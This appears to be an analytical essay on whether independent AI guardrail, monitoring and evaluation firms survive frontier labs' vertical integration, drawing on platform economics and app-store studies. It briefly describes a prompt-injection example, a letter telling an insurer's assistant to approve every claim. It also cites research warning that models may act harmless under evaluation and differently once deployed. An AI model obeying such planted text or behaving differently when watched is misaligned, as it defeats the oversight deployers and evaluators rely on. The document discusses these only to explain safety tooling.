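# Whether independent AI safety tools survive vertical integration by frontier labs

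## What are independent safety tools, and what does independence mean?

AI safety tools are products and services that test an AI model, monitor it in use, or filter its inputs and outputs. They are independent if they come from an organisation other than the company that trained the model. Their makers include start-ups that sell software by subscription, nonprofits funded by donations, and government institutes with their own research staff. The field is young. The British government began building its evaluation team, one of the largest in the world, only in November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

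A handful of frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs also make safety tools for themselves and their customers. They have started buying toolmakers, and they give outside evaluators access on terms that the labs largely set. Vertical integration means that a firm takes over a neighbouring stage of its supply chain, by building the product itself or by buying a supplier. Makers of operating systems, app stores and cloud services have long done this, repeatedly entering the markets of smaller firms that built on their platforms. Some of those firms adapted, while others disappeared. How far this history applies to AI safety depends on the tool and on what "independent" means.

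### One request, there and back

Suppose an insurance company builds an assistant that answers questions about claims. The insurer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a lab's model in its own product or work. A customer uploads a letter from a garage and asks when the repair money will arrive.

The insurer's application first builds a prompt from the customer's question, the text of the garage's letter, some pages of the policy and the insurer's standing instructions for the assistant. Before the prompt leaves the insurer's systems, a guardrail can check it. A guardrail is a filter or rule that examines a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. This one works only from the prompt's text. It might remove bank details, or catch an instruction hidden in the letter telling the assistant to approve every claim (a trick known as prompt injection).

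The prompt then goes to the lab through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to the model and receive answers. The lab may run more filters, which the insurer did not choose and usually cannot inspect. As the model produces a response, it generates intermediate reasoning and a large amount of internal numerical activity. The lab can record all of this, but the insurer receives only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

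In this case the model's first answer is an instruction to look up the claim in the insurer's database, not a message to the customer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI agents, meaning models that act through software over many steps, produce trajectories of decisions, tool calls and changes to the systems they touch. So the request goes through the loop several times, and a guardrail can check each pass. It might let the agent read a claim automatically but hold a payment above £500 until a human reviews it. A last guardrail can check that the final text contains no other customer's data before it goes to the customer.

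Meanwhile, a monitoring tool has been logging the model's behaviour in use and examining the logs to flag problems. Such tools are useful mainly for finding patterns across many requests. Forty letters from the same garage with the same hidden line look like fraud, even though one odd letter would mean little. A filter that handles each letter separately will miss that pattern. The insurer's monitor covers only the insurer's traffic, though, so the lab is better placed to notice if the garage is trying the same thing with six other insurers.

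An evaluation is a structured test, run separately from live requests, of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The insurer's engineers might run several thousand invented claims through the same path before launch, and again each time the lab updates the model. They can't rely on the lab's published scores alone, because the prompt format, settings and surrounding software are part of what a test measures, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* notes.

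The lab, or an outside evaluator to whom it has given access, tests the model directly, often before release and with better instruments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some evaluators versions of a model with fewer safeguards, and giving several of them the model's full reasoning. The insurer gets neither, which matters more now that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warns that such a model could appear harmless under evaluation and act differently once deployed, and concludes that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings.

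All three kinds of tool exist both inside and outside the lab. The outside versions can use only what the lab makes available through its API.

### Deployer tooling and lab assessment

The insurer's purchases all belong to one market, which we can call deployer tooling. The buyer wants to use a model safely, pays for the tool, and suffers if the tool is poor. Lakera and Guardrails AI built businesses on guardrails, Arize AI on monitoring, and Promptfoo, which OpenAI later bought, on testing. Some suppliers charge nothing. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, publishes safety benchmarks, and the AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations. Many of these products are cross-model tools, meaning they work with models from several competing labs, so an insurer that changes labs can keep its guardrails.

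In lab assessment, by contrast, the evaluator examines the lab and its models on behalf of the public, regulators and sometimes the lab's own board, who must decide how far to trust them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, the nonprofit METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. A deployer's monitoring tool could not have contributed much to that assessment, because the agents' activity never passes through a deployer's systems.

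*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a mature version of this market, in which auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify a lab's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. According to the paper, such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any paying user, assessments were one-off, and the contracts behind them were confidential.

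Nonprofits, companies and government bodies all supply lab assessments. The nonprofits include METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Accenture, a consultancy, and Irregular, a security company, work commercially. The government bodies are the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the other members of an international network, now called NAAIMES, that joins nine countries and the European Union (NAAIMES, 2026). Government evaluators can offer only limited assurance. The AI Security Institute thought the science too immature for evaluations to certify a system as safe, and described them instead as a way to check companies' claims, give developers feedback and warn governments.

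The customer is harder to identify, because the people who most need an assessment of a lab seldom pay for it, while the lab often does. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three possible jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm that the lab's own tests were sound, test the model again using their own methods, or provide expertise or staff the lab lacks. The Forum says this third job is less about evaluating safety claims. An assessor hired for it resembles a contractor more than an inspector. Public descriptions can blur this distinction. OpenAI, for example, counts as third-party assessment both the work of outside teams that apply their own methods and that of invited experts who try out a model and fill in structured surveys.

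Labs also help decide what counts as a good test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that the companies that make and sell AI are key players in designing and promoting evaluations, which then serve as marketing, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, treat who should develop a test as a separate question and consider government agencies, their contractors, grant-funded third parties and the labs. An outsider who faithfully runs a lab's test checks the lab's results, but not whether the lab chose the right test.

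The two markets have different buyers, but they support each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would give businesses and insurers a shared reference point, so that none would have to investigate a model alone. The insurance company in the example may never commission a lab assessment, but it would rely on one whenever it chose a model.

### Four dimensions of independence

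People call an evaluator independent for quite different reasons, and it helps to take these apart.

Ownership is the most visible aspect of independence. An organisation lacks independence in this respect if a lab owns it or controls its board. Holding shares in a lab can also compromise its independence, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

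Labs can fund safety organisations through fees, grants and free use of models. An organisation's financial independence depends on how much of its budget comes from the lab and whether payment is tied to the result. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on their findings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

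The access dimension covers what an organisation can examine and whose permission it needs. Deeper access makes an assessment better, but if the lab can withdraw it at will, the evaluator also has more to lose by annoying the lab. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reflects this distinction in its scoring, which counts an evaluator as controlling its resources only if it holds them for the whole funded period and no provider can take them back at will. A philanthropic grant meets this standard, while a lab's usage credits meet it only in part.

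The right to publish determines whether anyone else learns an assessor's results. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require assessors to get written approval before publishing research, and they treat anything an assessor produces using an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists several critical-minded organisations whose reports it has cleared, but the contract still allows it to refuse. For a guardrail vendor, the equivalent is a more limited right to tell its customers that one lab's model fails more often than another's.

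METR has some of these kinds of independence and lacks others. No lab owns it. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier lab employees, although it uses a significant amount of free model time from the companies. It is much less independent in its access to models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports, twelve of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose Chinese developers had released the files needed to run them, so METR did not need permission. METR's right to publish is also limited, since Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR responds to such redaction rights by telling readers whether anything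 important was withheld, though not what it was. Its Frontier Risk Report states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Like METR, a typical guardrail start-up depends on labs for access. No lab owns it and its revenue comes from its customers, but it could quickly lose a product line if a lab changed its API. It has more freedom than METR in what it publishes because it does not need a lab's approval.

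Other definitions differ slightly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a minimum of full editorial control, disclosed and managed conflicts of interest, and no significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the outcome. This minimum covers money and publication well but leaves access to be negotiated separately. Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator also needs the practical ability to run and repeat its tests and the institutional stability to keep operating. They observe that an evaluator may publish freely while its infrastructure remains precarious. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts, which it describes as harder to identify and contain than financial ones. The four dimensions measure independence from labs, so an evaluator could score perfectly on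 all of them and still be swayed by a ministry or a donor.

### Five ways a lab can integrate

A lab can bring safety tooling under its control by five routes, and only some of them involve buying anything.

1. It can build its own tool. Outside vendors remain free to sell theirs, but they now compete with a firm that knows the model from the inside.
2. It can bundle the tool, giving it away or including it in the price of the model. The outside product may be better and still lose its customers, because it has to be better by more than its price.
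3. It can buy a vendor, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo. Ownership changes at once. The tool may go on working with rival labs' models for as long as the new owner wishes.
4. It can contract an evaluator on its own terms. The evaluator stays a separate organisation, and the lab gains influence over what it examines, when, and what it may print. The pilots that place outside assessors inside labs, at Anthropic since October 2026 and at OpenAI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), with staff from four organisations, belong here.
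5. It can withhold access, by refusing it, delaying it, pricing it out of reach or returning less through the API. When this denies a rival what it needs in order to compete, economists call it foreclosure.

The list includes contracting and withholding because they can have the same effect on oversight as vertical integration, though they fall outside its textbook meaning, since the lab doesn't take over a firm and needn't make a product. Withholding may even be the easiest way to produce that effect when an evaluator must say either "pass" or "fail" and has too little evidence to say "fail". For this reason, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right.

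### How far labs resemble app stores

Research on earlier episodes of this kind distinguishes platform owners from complementors. A platform owner is a firm whose product others build on and whose interfaces, prices and rules they depend on. A complementor is an outside firm whose product adds value to the platform and needs the platform to work. Apple is a platform owner, and the developer of an iPhone app is a complementor. Apple decides which of the phone's functions an app may use, reviews apps before listing them, takes a commission on many sales and also makes apps of its own.

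A lab is in much the same position with a guardrail or monitoring vendor. It decides what its API returns, how much it charges, which uses its terms allow, and when to retire old models. If the lab stops returning a model's reasoning, a vendor's monitor can no longer analyse it, but the lab's own monitor still can. The vendor loses this feature even if the lab means no harm and has a sound reason, such as keeping competitors from copying the model.

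The comparison with apps replaced by a platform's built-in features works less well for evaluators, because an evaluator judges the platform owner. When phone makers built a torch into the phone, most torch apps became unnecessary, but people still had light. If a lab replaces an outside evaluation with an internal one of equal skill, the scores may be identical, but a regulator reading them now has to take the lab's word for them. The Frontier Model Forum makes a fair point that internal teams know their systems best, and it presents outside assessment as a complement to their work. But knowing the systems best doesn't settle whether outsiders should believe what those teams report.

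Labs also have different incentives from platform owners. A platform owner usually gains from good complementary products because they make the platform more attractive, but an evaluator makes a lab more attractive only if its verdict is favourable. Brundage and colleagues expect labs that pass rigorous audits to win business from governments and regulated industries. A lab that expects to pass therefore has a reason to invite auditors in, while one that expects to fail has a reason to keep them out or choose more lenient ones.

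Deployer tooling falls in between. A filter that stops bank details from leaking is much like the torch, because it only matters that it works, whoever made it. But when a monitoring tool shows the insurer that its lab's newest model ignores instructions more often than a rival's, the insurer can use it to judge the lab. A lab that supplied this tool would be reporting on itself.

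## When does a platform owner gain by displacing the firms that build on it?

Firms that depend on a platform often fear that its owner will take over their business. One argument holds that a platform owner with a monopoly has nothing to gain by doing so. Chicago School economists and lawyers made this argument influential in the late 1970s, when American competition law became less suspicious of vertical integration.

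A customer who uses two products together cares about their total price. If only one firm sells the first product, it can already charge what the pair is worth to the customer, minus the price of the second. If the firm takes over the second product and raises that product's price by a pound, the customer will pay a pound less for the first. The takeover therefore gives the firm no monopoly profit beyond what it was already collecting.

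Suppose only one lab sells a model, and supplying it costs the lab nothing. Buyers value the model at 10, or at 12 with a guardrail. Several vendors offer equally good guardrails that cost 1 per customer to supply, so competition pushes their price down to 1. The lab can then charge 11 for the model. If it drives out the vendors and sells its own guardrail, it collects 12 for the pair, spends 1 on the guardrail, and still earns 11.

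Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, develop this into a broader principle they call internalising complementary efficiencies. Customers will pay more for a platform when the products that go with it are good and cheap, so even a monopolist has a reason to open its platform whenever openness is efficient. Suppose competing developers would supply applications worth $100 to each user, while a monopoly would supply applications worth only $70. An owner that monopolised the applications and earned $20 per user from them would have to cut the platform's price by $30, leaving it $10 per user worse off. On this view, a lab should welcome improvements to a guardrail vendor's product.

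Farrell and Weiser also describe eight exceptions and complain that some regulators ignore the principle while others underestimate the exceptions. One weak point in the example above is the assumption that competition leaves the vendors no profit worth taking.

### Squeezing a vendor without replacing it

Now suppose only one vendor makes a good guardrail. It can charge 2, the full value the guardrail adds, and the lab can charge only 10 for the model. The vendor keeps a margin of 1 that the lab would like to have.

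*Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) shows how the lab can get some of it. In the paper's basic model, the sellers of the complement set their prices first, and the platform owner then sets the platform's price. Suppose the lab develops a worse guardrail, worth 1.5 to buyers, and offers it at its cost of 1. A buyer who chose it would gain 0.5, so the vendor must cut its price from 2 to 1.5 to match that deal. The lab can then charge 10.5 for the model, earning 0.5 more per customer even though it sells no guardrails.

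The table shows this case and some variations. It leaves out the tiny discount that would make a buyer choose one of two equally good offers.

| Situation | Guardrail price | Model price | Lab's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors compete | 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| One vendor, no rival | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Lab offers a worse guardrail at 1, its cost | 1.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
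| Lab offers the worse guardrail at 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Lab gives the worse guardrail away | 0 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 0 (vendor leaves) |

The lab earns more by pricing its guardrail below cost than at cost, provided that it can set its price first and stick to it. But if it gives the guardrail away, the vendor can't match the offer and leaves, so the lab has to pay for supplying a worse product. Blocking the vendor from the API would also leave the lab with 10.5, no more than it earns by offering its guardrail at cost. Farrell and Katz likewise find that a platform owner in their model never profits from excluding a vendor, though it may profit from threatening to, because it could demand a low price or an access fee in return for letting the vendor connect.

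If the lab sets the model's price first, it doesn't need its own guardrail to squeeze the vendor, because it can charge just under 11 and leave the vendor to sell for barely more than 1. But all these results assume that buyers are alike. Many customers use a model without an outside guardrail, and a lab that raised its general price to capture one vendor's margin would lose some of them. Squeezing a vendor should therefore be easiest where the lab negotiates separate prices with large customers.

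Squeezes also discourage outside research. Farrell and Katz consider two toolmakers that each invest in research for a chance of inventing a better tool. If we set the cost parameter in their example to one half, two independent firms each choose a one-in-three chance of success. When the platform owner takes over one of them, that firm raises its chance to one in two, because an invention is now profitable even if it only forces down the other firm's price. The remaining independent firm cuts its chance to one in four, and its expected profit falls by 44%. The chance that at least one firm succeeds rises, but the extra research costs more than that increase is worth.

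The platform owner might gain by promising not to squeeze the firms that build on it, since it benefits from their inventions. Farrell and Katz assume that such a promise would be too hard to enforce. A guardrail vendor has the same problem with a lab, which can change its prices, launch a competing product or alter its API after the vendor has spent its research budget.

### Bundling and shared customers

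A lab that squeezes a vendor still wants it to survive. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) describes a strategy that is more dangerous for the vendor, in which the owner of one platform enters another's market by bundling the two products and drawing on the customers they share. In 1998, for example, RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming media software. Microsoft included its own media player in Windows at no extra charge, and RealNetworks rapidly lost market share, even though Microsoft's player had no major functional advantage, according to the paper.

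To see why bundling works, suppose that customers' valuations of two products are evenly spread and independent. When the firms sell separately, each serves the half of the market that values its product most. One firm then sells only a bundle of its original product and a copy of its rival's, priced at the sum of the two old prices. The rival loses half its sales, keeping only the customers who value its product highly and the other firm's original product very little. Discounts don't help the rival much, because bundle buyers already have a substitute.

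Guardrail vendors are more exposed than this, since hardly anyone wants a guardrail without a model. But many people who buy a model never buy a guardrail. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that when the overlap is this lopsided, a bundle is unlikely to be profitable unless the extra product costs very little to add or the two products appeal to different people. A simple filter may be cheap enough to include for everyone, but human review or a test designed for one insurer isn't.

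According to work by the economist Michael Whinston, the single-profit argument requires that the complement's market be perfectly competitive, that the complement be useless without the monopolist's product, and that it have no economies of scale. Guardrails often don't meet these conditions. A cross-model tool is useful with other labs' models, and a vendor that sees more traffic learns about more attacks. If a lab takes away the customers who use its model, the vendor's product may get worse for its remaining customers.

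*Platform Envelopment* uses 42 cases to develop its theory rather than test it, so its evidence is suggestive, and we can't use the proportion of successes to estimate a vendor's chances. Some targets survived. For example, the security company Symantec kept its position when Microsoft added a malware removal tool to Windows.

Economists disagree about whether a platform owner hurts customers by selling its own products. *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) models an owner that sells on its own marketplace. It finds that banning the owner from selling there can leave consumers worse off, even if the owner copies outside products and steers customers towards its own. Rules against copying and steering work better than a ban in the most realistic cases. *Online trade platforms* (Anderson and Bedre-Defolie, 2022) finds that the owner's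 selling harms customers when their tastes vary and the owner can use its commission to control outside sellers' access.

*e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (Etro, 2023) surveys recent theory and concludes that the conditions for harmful entry are rarely met. (Etro disclosed in another paper that he was consulting for Amazon.) But this literature mostly covers the effects on customers and sellers. A model can also harm people who never bought anything from the lab, and entry that is good for customers may not be good for those people.

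### Four exceptions, tried on safety tools

The single-profit argument assumes that the lab can charge more for its model when guardrails get cheaper. It can't do so when a regulator caps the platform's price, which is one of Farrell and Weiser's exceptions, and competition between labs can have a similar effect. Suppose a rival lab sells an equally good model for 4. If the first lab forces the guardrail vendor's price down from 2 to 1.5, the buyer keeps the saving, because the lab would lose the customer by charging more than 4.

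Competition therefore removes the lab's reason to squeeze toolmakers, but it gives the lab a reason to sell guardrails for the profit they earn, or to include one so that customers choose its model. In *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026), competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers rather than to displace outside sellers. A vendor is still harmed if its product becomes a free feature. Low model prices could also hurt toolmakers, since Gilbert and Riordan show that a firm may shut out even a more efficient rival if it earns too little on the essential component and can make the rival's system work badly.

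A cross-model tool can make a lab's model more useful while also making the lab easier to leave. Netscape's web browser had a similar effect on Windows. It gave people a reason to use a computer, but developers could also write programs for it instead of for Windows. American courts found that Microsoft had tried to undermine the browser because of this threat.

Suppose moving to the rival lab costs a customer 2 in retesting and staff time. The first lab can charge 6 while its rival charges 4. If a neutral guardrail reduces the cost of moving to 0.5, the first lab can charge only 4.5. It loses 1.5 per customer, which is more than the vendor's whole margin. The rival has the opposite interest, because it wants those customers to move. This exception therefore applies most strongly to labs with many customers to lose. It is probably weaker for a simple filter than for a monitoring tool that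 holds years of logs, rules and test results, since the filter is only a small part of what a customer must replace.

In *Retailer-led Marketplaces* (Shelegia and Hervas-Drane), a retailer benefits from hosting outside sellers partly because it learns about products from them. A lab can learn from toolmakers too, but it already sees the requests sent to its own API. Owning a cross-model monitoring tool could also show it what customers send to rival labs and where rival models fail. If customers' contracts allow the lab to use that data, this is a reason to buy an established vendor instead of building a copy. But the lab gets this information only while its rivals' customers keep using the tool, which conflicts with any wish to make it harder for customers to switch labs.

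A lab that is liable for some of the harm its model causes may want customers to have a guardrail even if they wouldn't buy one themselves. Suppose a guardrail costs 1 to provide, a customer would pay only 0.5 for it, and it would save the lab 0.8 in expected claims. An outside vendor can't sell it to that customer at a profit, but the lab gains 0.3 by including it and charging 0.5 more. Bundling is efficient in this case, and a rule against it would make people less safe.

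The effect on monitoring tools is harder to predict. A lab that owns one can catch problems early, but it also accumulates records that may later show what it knew. The lab may prefer that the customer hold those records, especially if the contract makes the customer responsible for acting on them.

Legal limits on closing a platform can also discourage its owner from opening it. In an example that Farrell and Weiser use, a platform owner can earn $10 per customer by running applications itself. If it opens the platform, it will earn either $6 or $12, with equal odds. If the owner can close the platform again after a disappointing result and go back to earning $10, opening is worth $11 on average. If the law prevents that, opening is worth only $9, so the owner keeps the platform closed. A lab may make a similar calculation when deciding whether to show a model's reasoning to outside monitors,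 so a rule against withdrawing access could discourage the lab from granting it.

### Why a lab may want a credible outsider

An assessment of a lab's model is different because buyers can't easily check how safe the model is. Every lab has a reason to praise its own model, so buyers learn little from the praise. Suppose half of all models are safe and worth 10, and the other half are unsafe and worth 6. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay 8 for either. A lab with a safe model could charge 2 more if an evaluator that buyers trusted confirmed the model was safe. The lab can't get this benefit from an evaluator that buyers regard as part of the lab.

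However, a lab that needs a credible certificate doesn't necessarily need an informative one. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studies certifiers that examine sellers and choose what to tell buyers. He finds that, in some settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

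Suppose, for example, that models' values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each lab knows the value of its own model. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 2.5, which only the better half of labs will pay. If it instead gives the same certificate to every lab that pays, and buyers assume the worst about any lab without one, a certified model sells for the average value of 5 and an uncertified one for nothing. Every lab will then pay a fee of almost 5. The certifier earns four times as much as it would by publishing scores, and buyers learn nothing about which models are better.

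Real certifiers are seldom this extreme, but many reveal less than they know. Harbaugh and Rasmusen observe in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company, typically keep exact results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets an energy-use standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses.

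Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, but a lab that controls access can limit how many evaluators compete. His result also concerns sellers who already know their quality, whereas labs often don't know what a model will do until someone tests it. An evaluator may therefore discover a danger nobody knew about, which gives the lab reason both to hire a skilled evaluator and to keep the details private.

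Certification can still improve safety by rewarding labs for making better models. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that a certifier increases sellers' incentive to provide quality, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that buyers learn more when sellers pay for certification, because buyers suspect that a seller without a certificate has something to hide. If buyers commission the tests themselves, they can't infer anything about the seller from a missing certificate. This favours letting labs pay, but only if buyers trust the certifier and know that the lab could have obtained a certificate. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that rigorous audits barely existed, so buyers can't conclude much from a lab's lack of one.

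### What we should expect to see

In tools for deployers, squeezes are likely to be most common where one vendor earns a high margin and labs face little competition on model prices. The vendor will probably cut its prices even if few customers adopt the lab's version, and outside research will probably fall before vendors start to close. Where labs compete fiercely, they are likely to include cheap tools with their models instead, to attract customers. They are less likely to bundle expensive services tailored to one customer.

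Labs with many customers to lose should also be less willing than their challengers to support cross-model tools. After such a lab buys one, its support for rival models should gradually get worse. If the lab instead keeps improving that support for years, either the tool does little to help customers switch or the lab values the data and sales from the tool more than the customers it loses.

If the theory is right, labs will rarely buy the evaluators that assess them, because ownership would destroy much of an assessment's value. They should instead prefer contracts that let them influence access, timing and publication. Voluntary assessments should produce broad public verdicts and detailed private reports, with more detail made public where the law requires it or several evaluators have access. Labs that expect good results should volunteer first, and once most labs have volunteered, those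 that refuse should start to lose customers. It would be strong evidence against the theory if a lab bought a leading evaluator and regulators and large customers still trusted that evaluator's reports about the lab.

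## What happened to app developers when platform owners entered their markets?

iPhone developers call it "Sherlocking" when Apple builds an outside app's function into its own software, after Apple's search tool Sherlock, which took over the features of an app called Watson. They have good reason to dread it, but in the broadest study so far the main casualties were apps that nobody had launched yet.

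In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) examined 22 markets that Apple entered between 2016 and 2021 with products such as a translation app and sleep tracking. Leyden compared apps in these markets with similar apps on Google's Play Store, where Google had rarely entered the same market at the same time. Leyden used a language model to measure how closely each app's description resembled that of Apple's product, and followed the apps for nine months before and after Apple's entry.

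After platform owners entered these markets, the number of new apps fell by about 22%. The number of apps leaving did not change on average, although it fell significantly in 32% of the markets and rose significantly in 27%. Established developers kept updating their apps about as often as before. This partly fits the theory that outside research declines before vendors start to close, but the decline here came from fewer newcomers entering.

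The average price of established rival apps rose by $0.42, from a base of about $0.75, even though Apple's products were free. The increase came mainly from free apps that began to charge, as few paid apps became much more expensive. Leyden's leading explanation is that Apple took the users who cared most about price, leaving developers with a smaller group who were willing to pay. This effect is missing from the simple model of a squeeze, in which all buyers are alike and a vendor cuts its price when the platform owner offers a cheaper substitute.

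Rivals' prices rose by $0.59 when Apple built the function into the iPhone's operating system, compared with only about $0.05 when it released a separate app that users had to find and install. The share of free apps also fell by 7.6 percentage points when Apple built the function in.

The average price increase came mostly from a handful of markets, and three-quarters of the markets showed no significant change in established apps' prices. Apps that were only moderately similar to Apple's product gained ratings faster after Apple's entry, which suggests more users, while the most similar apps seem to have done worse. The price and ratings results cover only apps that lasted the full 18 months, so they exclude developers who gave up. Nine months is also a short time in which to observe business failures.

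### Threats, attention and room to move

Developers can react before a platform owner enters their market. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) separates the effect of this threat from the effect of entry itself, using the fact that Apple and Google often copied each other. In 31 cases between 2007 and 2015, Apple entered a market on the iPhone. Google entered the same market on Android in 84% of those cases, usually after Apple. An Android developer who saw Apple launch a podcast app could therefore guess that Google would launch one too.

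Wen and Zhu studied three such cases: torches, podcasts, and Guided Access, a feature that keeps a device locked to a single app. They compared the threatened apps with apps in the same categories from developers who faced no threat. Threatened developers reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%. The same developers updated their other apps 4% more and introduced 3% to 10% more new apps. Many of the threatened apps already offered much the same features, so some of the lost innovation may have had little value.

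Google's entry into photography led developers of photography apps to innovate more. Google released its Photos app in May 2015, with free unlimited storage and no advance announcement. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps from three months before the launch to three months after. They separated major updates from bug fixes by searching developers' release notes for signs of new features. The launch raised a photography app's chance of a major update in a given month by 9.6 percentage points, a large increase given that fewer than 2% of the monthly observations in the whole sample included one.

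Foerderer and colleagues favour an attention effect as the explanation. They argue that the publicity around Photos drew users to photography apps in general, and that these users supplied demand and ideas. Photography apps did receive more reviews after the launch, and allowing for the change in reviews reduced the launch's estimated effect on updates by about a third. But a major update can itself prompt people to write reviews, which weakens this evidence. Another possible explanation is that developers were racing to keep up with Google, but then the apps whose ratings had suffered should have innovated most, and they didn't.

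Facebook's integration of Instagram, which it had bought, also seems to have drawn attention to photo-sharing apps in general. Li and Agarwal (2017), in *Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets*, found that users got more value from Instagram after Facebook integrated it more closely, and used it much more for sharing photos on Facebook. According to Foerderer and colleagues' summary, demand for other photo-sharing apps rose as well. The study concerns users' choices, so it doesn't show whether rival developers invested more as a result.

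Threatened developers face the prospect of competing with the platform owner without gaining extra users, which helps explain why Wen and Zhu's results differ from those for Google Photos. The type of product probably mattered too, because a phone's built-in torch leaves little for a torch app to do, whereas a photography developer can still work on filters, collages or professional editing.

Larger developers tended to do better. In the published version of their paper, Foerderer and colleagues (2018) report that the attention effect was strongest for larger and more diversified firms. Wen and Zhu found that developers with popular apps went against the trend, increasing innovation on those apps by 7.8%. They had predicted this, reasoning that a large user base makes a developer a strong competitor if Google stays out and an attractive purchase if it enters.

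A developer's response also depends on whether it can sell elsewhere. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) examines what happened when Apple introduced its Files app in 2017. Developers who sold only through Apple's store worked harder on the affected apps, while those who also sold through Google's store shifted effort to their apps there.

Even the identity of the platform owner doesn't reliably predict the result. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's launches helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, but that Google's had a negative effect on Android. Google Photos may have been an unusual case.

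### Where platform owners choose to enter

Platform owners don't pick markets at random, which complicates all these studies. If Google enters a category that is about to boom, outside apps there will gain users anyway and Google's entry will look helpful, while Apple's entry into a category that developers are already abandoning will look harmful.

In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) tracked 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them itself, or 3%. Amazon favoured products with high sales and good reviews. It tended to avoid those whose sellers spent a lot of time answering customers' questions, perhaps because it didn't want to take on that work or discourage sellers from doing it.

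Zhu and Liu then matched the products Amazon had entered with similar ones it had left alone. Amazon's entry increased demand for the products and lowered shipping costs for customers, but it discouraged the affected sellers from growing on the platform. However, matching accounts only for differences researchers can observe, and Amazon knows much more about its customers than researchers can see on its product pages. The sellers were also in a weaker position than most app developers because Amazon was offering the identical item.

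Apple seems to choose markets differently. Leyden cites work by Halckenhaeusser and colleagues showing that it tends to enter categories where users are dissatisfied, innovation is limited and a few firms dominate. New apps in such categories might have declined even without Apple's entry. Comparing them with apps in Google's store addresses much of this problem, because a category that is weak on both platforms affects both groups. The comparison would fail if Apple picked categories that were getting worse only on the iPhone, but Leyden's checks of the months before entry suggest that the fall in new apps had not already begun.

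The other two designs leave more room for doubt. Photography and entertainment apps had followed similar paths for three months before Google Photos, but that doesn't rule out a coming boom in phone photography. Wen and Zhu use Apple's entry as a sign that Google will follow, yet Apple's launch might also have changed what Android users wanted. With only three markets, one unusual case could change the result considerably.

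Intel, by contrast, tried to persuade outside firms that it wouldn't exploit them. It needed other companies to build devices and software that made its processors more useful, because it couldn't enter all those markets itself. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that these companies rationally feared Intel would squeeze them once they had invested. Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to reassure them. An earlier version of the paper describes the aim as a double commitment to make money in the markets Intel entered, but not too much.

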